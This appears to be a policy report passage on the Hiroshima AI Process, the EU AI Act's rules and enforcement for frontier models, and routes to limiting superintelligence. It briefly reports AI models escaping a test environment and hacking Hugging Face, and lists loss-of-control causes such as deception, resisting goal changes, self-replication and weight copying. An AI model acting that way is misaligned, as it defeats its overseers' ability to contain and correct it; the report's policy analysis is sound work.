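Japan has extended the process well beyond the G7. It led the creation of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024, and by March 2026 the group had 66 members, including the EU, according to *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The member list in *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, includes Nigeria, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam, as well as the United Kingdom and the United States.

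Members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group declare support for the spirit of the process, but they don't undertake to make their companies follow the code or submit reports. In March the group met in Tokyo and adopted an action plan for the following year, to carry out "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). According to *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026), a summary in Japanese by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the plan consists largely of workshops, seminars and shared information. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among those sharing information. In one project, the ministry, a Singaporean government agency and Fayston Preparatory School examine how the reporting framework fits with national rules.

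That project could be useful, because countries that understand each other's requirements can more easily recognise each other's tests. However, the group's size is poor evidence of support for a limit, because joining requires very little of a government, and some of the 66 might leave if membership meant restricting their own companies.

### Whether to build on the process

The best argument for building on the process is that all seven G7 governments and the EU have accepted a common text on independent testing, theft of model weights, incident reporting and models that train other models. Negotiators who wanted a stricter agreement could reuse its language without renegotiating every definition. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see the code as common ground from which the G7 members could bring their AI policies closer together.

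Another advantage is that the United States takes part. It belongs to the Friends Group, and three leading US developers have now reported twice, at a time when US officials could easily have dismissed the process as foreign regulation. Japan also has reason to keep the process going. The process costs little because the OECD already has the form, the website and a routine for publishing answers, and companies mainly spend staff time.

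However, there is little evidence that reporting changes what frontier developers do. Participants mostly described internal benefits, such as clearer responsibilities and better coordination. Bogen and colleagues think reporting may encourage organisations with less mature processes to improve them, which is worthwhile but mostly concerns firms that will never train a frontier model. They recommend encouraging companies to describe how their governance has changed over time, which the first reports evidently didn't make clear. OpenAI's changes in August followed an incident in its own tests. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, Hersey (2025) noted how often organisations in the OECD's analysis cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach, so some of what they reported under a voluntary code was probably preparation for a compulsory law.

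The process might still have a slow effect, because once companies have described a practice in public, governments can more easily require it and competitors find it harder to call it impossible. This would justify keeping the framework and asking companies better questions. But a government that wants to stop a dangerous training run within the next few years can't rely on the process.

### A threshold, an auditor and a consequence

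The framework would need a common threshold for deciding which organisations it covers before it could set a limit. The OECD's definition of advanced AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, so a school and a frontier developer can report under the same scheme. The framework would also need to define the result at which a developer has to stop. Several companies have written their own stopping thresholds, but a company can move its threshold when it becomes inconvenient.

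The G7 could begin by using the questionnaire to ask each frontier developer what measured capability would make it stop training, who would make the decision, and which authority it would inform and how soon. Adding these questions would take almost no effort, and the answers would show how much the companies' rules differ. Agreeing on one threshold would be much harder, because the developers with the loosest rules would have to stop earlier than they had planned.

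An auditor would then have to check the answers. As a modest start, Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what findings. The OECD may already request supporting information that it doesn't publish, which gives it a limited basis for doing more. But to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, an auditor needs access to the model during training and people able to test it. National bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute are better placed for that than the OECD. Governments could also examine how well each country supervises its developers, much as members of the Financial Action Task Force review one another's controls on money laundering.

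The penalty is the weakest part of the present system, because losing a place on a web page would matter little to a company with hundreds of millions of customers. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy or fund AI. A stricter version would exclude any developer that refused or failed an audit. Each G7 government could try this under its own purchasing rules, without a treaty, and it would give Meta and xAI a reason to take part. It would not be enough to stop a company that expected to earn far more from superintelligence than from government contracts. To stop such a company, an authority would need the legal power to halt a training run or impose fines large enough to make continuing unprofitable.

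These additions would also make the scheme less attractive to volunteers. Participants object even to a ranking, and some of the largest developers stay away even though they would only have to describe themselves. If the G7 tightened the rules but left participation optional, the companies with the most to lose could stop reporting. To prevent this, governments would have to make the central duties compulsory in their own laws, as the EU has done with the AI Act. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their obligations under the Act.

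## What the EU AI Act already requires of the most capable models

Unlike the Hiroshima process, the AI Act has a common threshold, an authority that can check developers' claims, and fines. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

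Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Act calls the most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

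### Which models fall into the category

According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes this year's amendments, a model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities", which in practice means that it matches the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. In doing so, it can consider test results, the number of users, and how far the model can act on its own or use tools.

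Testing takes time and experts disagree about the results, so the Act also has a numerical shortcut. The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

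6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act covers the model. With the same number of parameters, the developer could stay below 10^25 only by training on fewer than about 4.2 trillion tokens.

The formula estimates the compute used in the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute, so later stages such as reinforcement learning add to the total. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into smaller runs.

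A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the developer bears the burden of showing from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as presenting a systemic risk.

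### When developers must notify the Commission

*Article 52* of the AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company plans a model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can do the calculation above in advance. The Commission could therefore learn about a large training run months before the model is finished.

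This notification is the earliest warning in the Act, and an agreement on superintelligence would need something like it. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before it trains the model, and the Commission has no specific power to refuse permission. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets.

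### Evaluation, mitigation, incidents and security

The main duties are in Article 55. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The inclusion of "development" matters in the dispute about internal models.

Developers must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Hiroshima code contains similar provisions, but the Act's are compulsory.

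The Act does not define how much risk is too much, and the main guidance on that question is in a voluntary code. A developer could test its model thoroughly, find a danger, add some safeguards and argue that it had mitigated the risk, and the Act would not settle whether it should have stopped instead.

### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that follow the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but only until the EU has a formal technical standard. Those that don't follow it must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

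Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework that describes how they will assess and control risks throughout a model's life. They must examine four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive hacking;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

They also have to look for other systemic risks their model might create, for example to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

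The Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, resistance to goal changes, self-replication, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. Signatories therefore already have to assess recursive self-improvement, though they have not promised to avoid it.

The developer then defines its own tiers for each risk, mostly in terms of measurable capabilities. A company might place a model in one hacking tier if it can attack poorly protected systems and in a higher one if it can break into well-defended networks unaided. At least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. The developer explains which tiers it would find acceptable and with what safeguards, and it leaves a safety margin because tests can miss abilities.

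Signatories promise to proceed with development, sale or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, or if they expect the risks to become unacceptable soon, they must first take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, restricting access to it, or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. This conditional pause covers development as well as release, and is probably the strongest commitment to stop that leading developers have made to a public authority.

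However, a company that wants to continue can set its highest acceptable risk tier too leniently or overestimate its safeguards. One company could stop while another with an equally dangerous model continued, and both would be following their frameworks. OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models has the same weakness, but in the EU's system the AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, can ask for the evidence behind them, and can reject a judgement that falls short of the Act.

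Signatories also arrange outside evaluations in most cases, but may skip them if a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Unlike the Hiroshima code, the code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including one in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere), and ten days for a death.

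Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI has never reported under the Hiroshima process, but it has accepted the part of the EU code that matters most for superintelligence. Meta has accepted neither the Hiroshima process nor the code, but the Act's legal duties still apply to it.

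### How the Commission can enforce the rules

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can also act without an alert.

The Commission will usually start by asking questions. Under Article 91 of the Act, it may demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, which is an important difference from the OECD's questionnaire, where nobody checks the answers.

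Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the provider's answers are insufficient. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its consent.

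Article 93 of the Act gives the European Commission its strongest powers. Where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

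Withdrawing a model from a market of 27 countries would be expensive for its developer, but it would not stop the developer from training a more capable successor or selling the same model elsewhere. The Commission might argue that pausing training counts as reducing risk, but Article 93 does not mention training runs and no court has considered the point.

Companies can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these legally binding. If a developer offered to halt at a certain capability, that promise could become a legal duty.

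Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, which could include a well-funded laboratory with few sales. The Commission must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Even the maximum fine may not deter a company that believes it is close to superintelligence.

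### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Developers had a year to comply before the European Commission could penalise them. During that time the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They continued after 2 August 2026, when the formal powers began. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

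The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The requests covered copyright as well as security and safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so they were partly a routine check of the whole industry.

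The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. In one of them, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

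The scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the breach had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Anthropic's first search of its own records missed some incidents, so a legal duty to answer completely is useful even when a company has been open.

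The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not yet announced an evaluation under Article 92, a market restriction or a fine under these rules. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month.

Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that will survive in court. The AI Office is also small for its task. A Commission official told Soares that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models.

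In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell say the Commission should use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results. The AI Office may be moving in this direction. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it is looking for experts on "embedded evaluations", which presumably involve evaluators working inside a developer's organisation.

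The Commission also has to consider how the US government would react. When it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers that the AI Office would investigate are American, so its first large fine under the AI Act would probably cause a trade dispute too.

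### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules and give companies more time to comply. The most important delays concern "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. This category is separate from general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
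|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
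| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The amendments also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot and the model behind it can therefore have the same supervisor if one company makes both.

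The European Commission's edition of the Act shows no Omnibus amendments to the articles on classification, notification, evaluation, market restrictions or fines. The EU therefore relaxed its timetable for ordinary uses of AI but left the rules for the most capable models intact. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants stricter limits, because the rules survived a year in which companies and several governments pressed for less regulation. But legislators missed an opportunity to close the gaps that matter for superintelligence.

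### The gaps for superintelligence

The Act does not limit how capable a model may become. The developer of a model trained with 10^28 operations would have the same legal duties as the developer of one trained with 10^25, a thousandth of the compute. The developer of the larger model would have to take greater risks into account, but would not need anyone's permission to continue. In November the member states discussed the automation of AI research at an AI Board meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Act does not set a point at which such automation must stop.

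Another gap is that the duties apply only to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. They would not cover a company that sold its superintelligence only outside the EU. On a narrow reading, they would also not cover a company that kept the model to itself and used it to trade shares or design drugs.

Under Article 2, the Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A company that sold the same model to civilian customers in the EU would still have to follow the Act's rules for its civilian business. But any state, including an EU member, could build superintelligence as a weapon without breaking the Act.

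The exclusion of research matters more immediately. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies a second exclusion in Article 2. Lawyers have argued that these provisions put testing beyond the Commission's reach, as Constantin reported, and this summer's incidents happened during tests. According to the commentary published by Huxiu, the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face were in internal testing, and the company did not intend to release them. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can act against a model that misbehaves only after its release, even if the model escapes during internal testing.

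There are also good arguments that the Act applies to a model before its release. Developers must mitigate risks that stem from a model's development, and they must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold. Neither duty would make much sense if the law did not apply until release. The Commission's guidelines also treat the main training run as the start of a model's life. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them until the Court of Justice rules otherwise.

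The dispute over models that a company uses only internally is largely about Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act. It exempts a company from the rules when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Read by itself, this suggests that an AI company running a very powerful model on its own premises has to follow the rules.

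A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and the Act's articles refer to placing a model on the market. The Commission's case is strong if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU or uses it to run a service there, because internal testing is then a stage in the life of a product that the Act clearly covers. The case is weakest for a model that a company never intends to release and uses only for AI research.

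That weakest case is also the most likely setting for recursive self-improvement. A company could run the whole cycle on unreleased models while its European customers saw only older, less capable products. The AI Office can still question such a company, because it sells other models in the EU and has to show that it manages their risks properly. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment appear to take this approach. But questioning a company about an internal model gives the Office much less control than ordering it to stop the model would, and a company that challenged such an order in court would have a reasonable chance of winning.

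## How EU law could be extended to stop or delay a model

The EU could settle the dispute over internal models by changing its own rules. In September it maintained that regulators already had the powers they needed, but legal experts questioned how far those powers extend (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission could make some changes almost alone, but a ban would need the Parliament and most national governments.

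### New guidelines or a revised code of practice

The Commission can revise its guidelines on general-purpose models at any time. It published the current ones in July 2025, about three months after it began consulting on them. It could state in new guidelines that the Act covers a model that does AI research inside a company if the company plans to sell that model or a successor in the EU. It could also state that a model's escape during testing counts as a serious incident. Developers would then know when to expect an investigation. But guidelines aren't binding, so they can't create a duty to stop.

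A revised code of practice could go further, because companies would agree to it. Independent experts drafted the first code in about ten months, with the AI Office coordinating. Signatories currently choose their own highest acceptable level of risk. A revision could set one level for all of them and require them to halt training when the risk exceeds it, which would be a common conditional pause. Getting companies to sign would be difficult, because the code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign even the present one.

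Martino Lena (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She wants a public taxonomy that makes the choices visible without prescribing them. This wouldn't delay a model directly, but it would help the AI Office challenge a company that had stopped testing too early.

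### A delegated act changing the classification criteria

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. The AI Act gives it this power over the compute threshold and the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection requires a majority of all the Parliament's members (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council, so a delegated act is easier to pass than to block. With drafting and consultation, the process would probably take between six months and a year.

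The Commission could, for example, add a measure of how much AI research a model can do unaided, which would help it classify a dangerous model that needed relatively little training compute. But classification alone would not make the developer stop. The EU treaties also limit delegated acts to "non-essential" parts of a law. Turning 10^25 operations from a threshold into a ceiling would change the Act's basic design, so the Commission couldn't do it by delegated act.

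### Using the existing power to restrict a model

The Commission can already order a model off the EU market under Article 93, but only if an evaluation supports a serious concern. It has never used this power, so any estimate of how long the process would take is a guess, though a few months seems plausible if the developer cooperates. The developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts, but the order would stay in force unless the judges suspended it. The model could therefore be off the market for the years that a case can take.

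This is the only quick route that could deny European customers a particular model against its developer's will, though it would have little effect on a model still in training.

### Adding a practice to the prohibited list

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The Commission must assess once a year whether this list needs changing and report its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The duty lasts as long as the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which initially runs until August 2029. The Commission doesn't have to propose anything after a review, and it can't add a ban by delegated act.

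A new ban has to go through the ordinary legislative procedure. After the Commission proposes a text, the Parliament and the Council each settle their position, and negotiators from the three institutions look for a compromise that both the Parliament and the Council can adopt. If a majority of all its members agree, the Parliament can formally ask the Commission for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons.

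The EU recently extended its law quickly, using the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission's original proposal of 19 November 2025 did not include this ban. Two parliamentary committees proposed it in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament backed their position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

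Talks with the Council first collapsed over rules for machinery and medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*), but the two sides reached a deal on 7 May (IDPC, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*), and the Council followed on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Companies had until 2 December to comply.

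The process took just over a year, and the ban applied little more than eight months after the Parliament first voted for it. But this was close to a best case, because the legislators already had a bill they could attach the ban to, they were in a hurry as other deadlines in the Act were about to pass, and hardly anyone defends the banned practice. A ban on superintelligence would have none of these advantages at present. The Commission is pursuing a Cloud and AI Development Act, but a ban would fit badly in it because its aims include tripling the EU's computing capacity.

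The wording of the image ban is a useful template. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers systems that companies sell to make the banned images and those they sell without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Legislators could use the same structure for superintelligence, so that a developer couldn't escape the ban by saying it had only meant to build a better assistant.

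A ban in Article 5 would cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it first uses the system itself in the EU for its intended purpose, so the ban could apply to some internal systems that the rules for general-purpose models may miss. The maximum fine, 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, is also more than twice the maximum for breaching the model rules. But the Act would still exclude research and testing before a system is put into service, so a developer could lawfully train a superintelligence and would break the law only when it started using it.

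Supporters of a ban would also take a risk by reopening the Act, because companies that want weaker rules for frontier models could seek amendments too. The Omnibus added a prohibition but also postponed other rules. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led work on it, told the Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

### A new regulation covering training and internal use

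To stop a model before anyone uses it, the EU would need a law that applies to training. Such a law could require a developer to get permission for a large training run, admit inspectors during the run and halt it on their order.

Hungary has come closest to proposing that EU law be extended in this way. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper that suggested creating a team of EU experts called the Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST. The team could join a developer's work while a model was being built and tested, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop a model it judged dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. Arriving at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that studies, ministerial declarations and companies' voluntary promises were no longer enough.

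The AI Office could now try placing evaluators inside companies that agree to have them. Giving those evaluators the power to stop development would require legislation, because the Commission can't give its staff legal powers that the AI Act doesn't contain. Legislators would also have to decide what evidence justifies a stop, who hears appeals and whether training may continue during an appeal.

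A reasonable estimate is that an EU law on training would take two to three years, unless a serious accident changes governments' priorities. The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The same procedure can be much faster in an emergency. The EU adopted its COVID-19 travel certificate in June 2021, less than three months after the Commission proposed it. But governments wanted the certificate to reopen travel before the summer, whereas a law on training would impose large costs on an industry that many of them want to attract.

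A liability law would be a less direct way to slow developers down. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei, interviewed by Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the case for a new attempt. If victims could easily claim compensation for harm that a model causes during testing, companies would have a financial reason to isolate their test machines properly. But compensation comes after the damage, so it is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm.

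### What others have proposed

Risto Uuk, who leads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work, wants the EU to adopt "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also wants Europe to say what it will do if nobody can show that a system remains under meaningful human control, as he told Soares and Jahangir (2026) in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*. This last demand would put the burden of proof on the developer, but he did not say there which capability should trigger a halt. In October 2025 his institute organised a statement calling for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

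*EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the campaign group PauseAI's account of its own event, quotes several MEPs who share the concern. PauseAI's chief executive told them that the AI Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence.

On 12 November the Parliament instead called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and with the EU in a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133. That is more than the 361 votes the Parliament would need to formally request a law, but MEPs can support a non-binding appeal without deciding which companies would have to stop. None of these proposals has yet been drafted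 as an amendment that lawyers can examine.

### The legal limits

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows laws that make the single market work. Two tobacco cases show how far that power extends. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising, because much of it did nothing to help trade or fair competition between member states. In 2004 it upheld a ban on selling a type of oral tobacco, because national rules on the product differed and were obstructing trade.

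A ban on selling superintelligence resembles the oral tobacco ban and would probably survive a court challenge. A ban on training a model for a company's own use is harder to defend, because the company isn't trading the model. The Commission could argue that different national limits would distort competition and encourage developers to move to the most lenient country. This argument would be much stronger if a few member states passed such limits first.

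Other treaty articles are less useful. *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), which the Italian MEP Dario Tamburrano published on his website, asks for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, mentions the race towards superintelligence, and cites the EU's powers over industry and research. Those powers suit funding programmes, and the article on industry expressly rules out harmonising national laws. The EU can sometimes act without a specific power, but all 27 governments would have to agree.

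A ban must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose and no more restrictive than necessary. Judges usually give legislators wide discretion on complex technical questions, and EU law allows precautions before the science is certain. A pause that ends when a developer proves its safeguards would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, because it is less restrictive. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November by the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, gives such a pause some support by describing safety and security as "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". But it recommends stronger testing and safeguards for risky or hard-to-reverse uses, not a prohibition, so a company's lawyers could also cite it against a pause.

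National security is the firmest limit on extending EU law, because the EU treaties leave it to each member state. Deleting the AI Act's national security exemption wouldn't remove that limit. The EU might still regulate a private company that works for a government, since in 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when governments made telecoms companies keep customer data for security reasons. A superintelligence programme run by a defence ministry would remain outside EU law, and only a treaty between states could cover it.

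### Would a European ban change anything abroad?

MEPs sceptical of a European limit point out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Europe also runs only about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026), so a ban on training inside the EU would leave at least 95% of that capacity untouched. The ban would bind Mistral, which is not the company most likely to build superintelligence first, but an American or Chinese competitor could continue.

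The usual reply is that foreign companies will change their products to keep European customers, and there is good evidence for this. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Several leading US developers have also signed the EU's code of practice. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для ШІ* (2026) summarises an interview in which the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission's requests for information also went to some Chinese companies.

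Other companies have kept the product and restricted it by location. In 2024 Meta released Llama models that handle images as well as text, but withheld them from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures made with Grok, the social network X said it would block users from making such images of real people in places where the images are illegal. In March a Dutch court imposed daily fines of €100,000 on Grok's developer, xAI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence Europe's *No. 007* (2026). The new EU ban means in practice that Grok may no longer undress people in pictures, according to Monitor's *EU prepovedala slačenje z umetno inteligenco* (2026). None of these measures required xAI to stop developing more capable models.

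Market access clearly changes what companies offer Europeans, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they build. A developer can cheaply add a filter for one region and leave the same model running everywhere else, but it can't pause a training run only in Europe. If the EU let developers sell a model there only if they followed its training rules for all their models, they would have to follow those rules worldwide or leave the EU market. The EU took a similar approach in its 2023 deforestation law, which bars certain goods produced on recently cleared land anywhere in the world, but it has postponed the law more than once after complaints from trading partners and industry.

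Europe would also suffer if the companies left. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It focuses on access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. A government that accepts this reasoning will hesitate to threaten the companies it depends on for those models.

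The strategy aims to triple Europe's share of computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and to use the supply-chain chokepoints Europe already controls, especially the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. With more capacity of its own, Europe could more easily exclude a dangerous foreign model, but even at 15% it would still rely on other governments to stop the model's training.

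## From joint statement to binding agreement: procedures and precedents

Limiting AI training outside Europe requires the agreement of the governments there, through a treaty or matching national laws. The constitutional procedures for making a treaty differ a good deal between the EU and the other G7 members.

### How the EU joins a treaty

Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Commission recommends opening negotiations and the Council, which represents the national governments, decides whether to authorise them. This authorisation is called the negotiating mandate, and the Council usually attaches instructions to it. On a subject like AI, the Commission then negotiates for the whole EU and consults national officials during the talks. It must keep the Parliament informed, but the Parliament's members take no part in the negotiations.

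Once the text is final, the Council decides whether the EU will sign it. The Parliament must then consent if the treaty covers a field in which it makes laws together with the Council, as it does for AI. It can accept or refuse the text but can't change it. The Council then concludes the treaty, and the EU ratifies it. The Council normally makes these decisions by qualified majority, but it needs unanimity on subjects such as tax.

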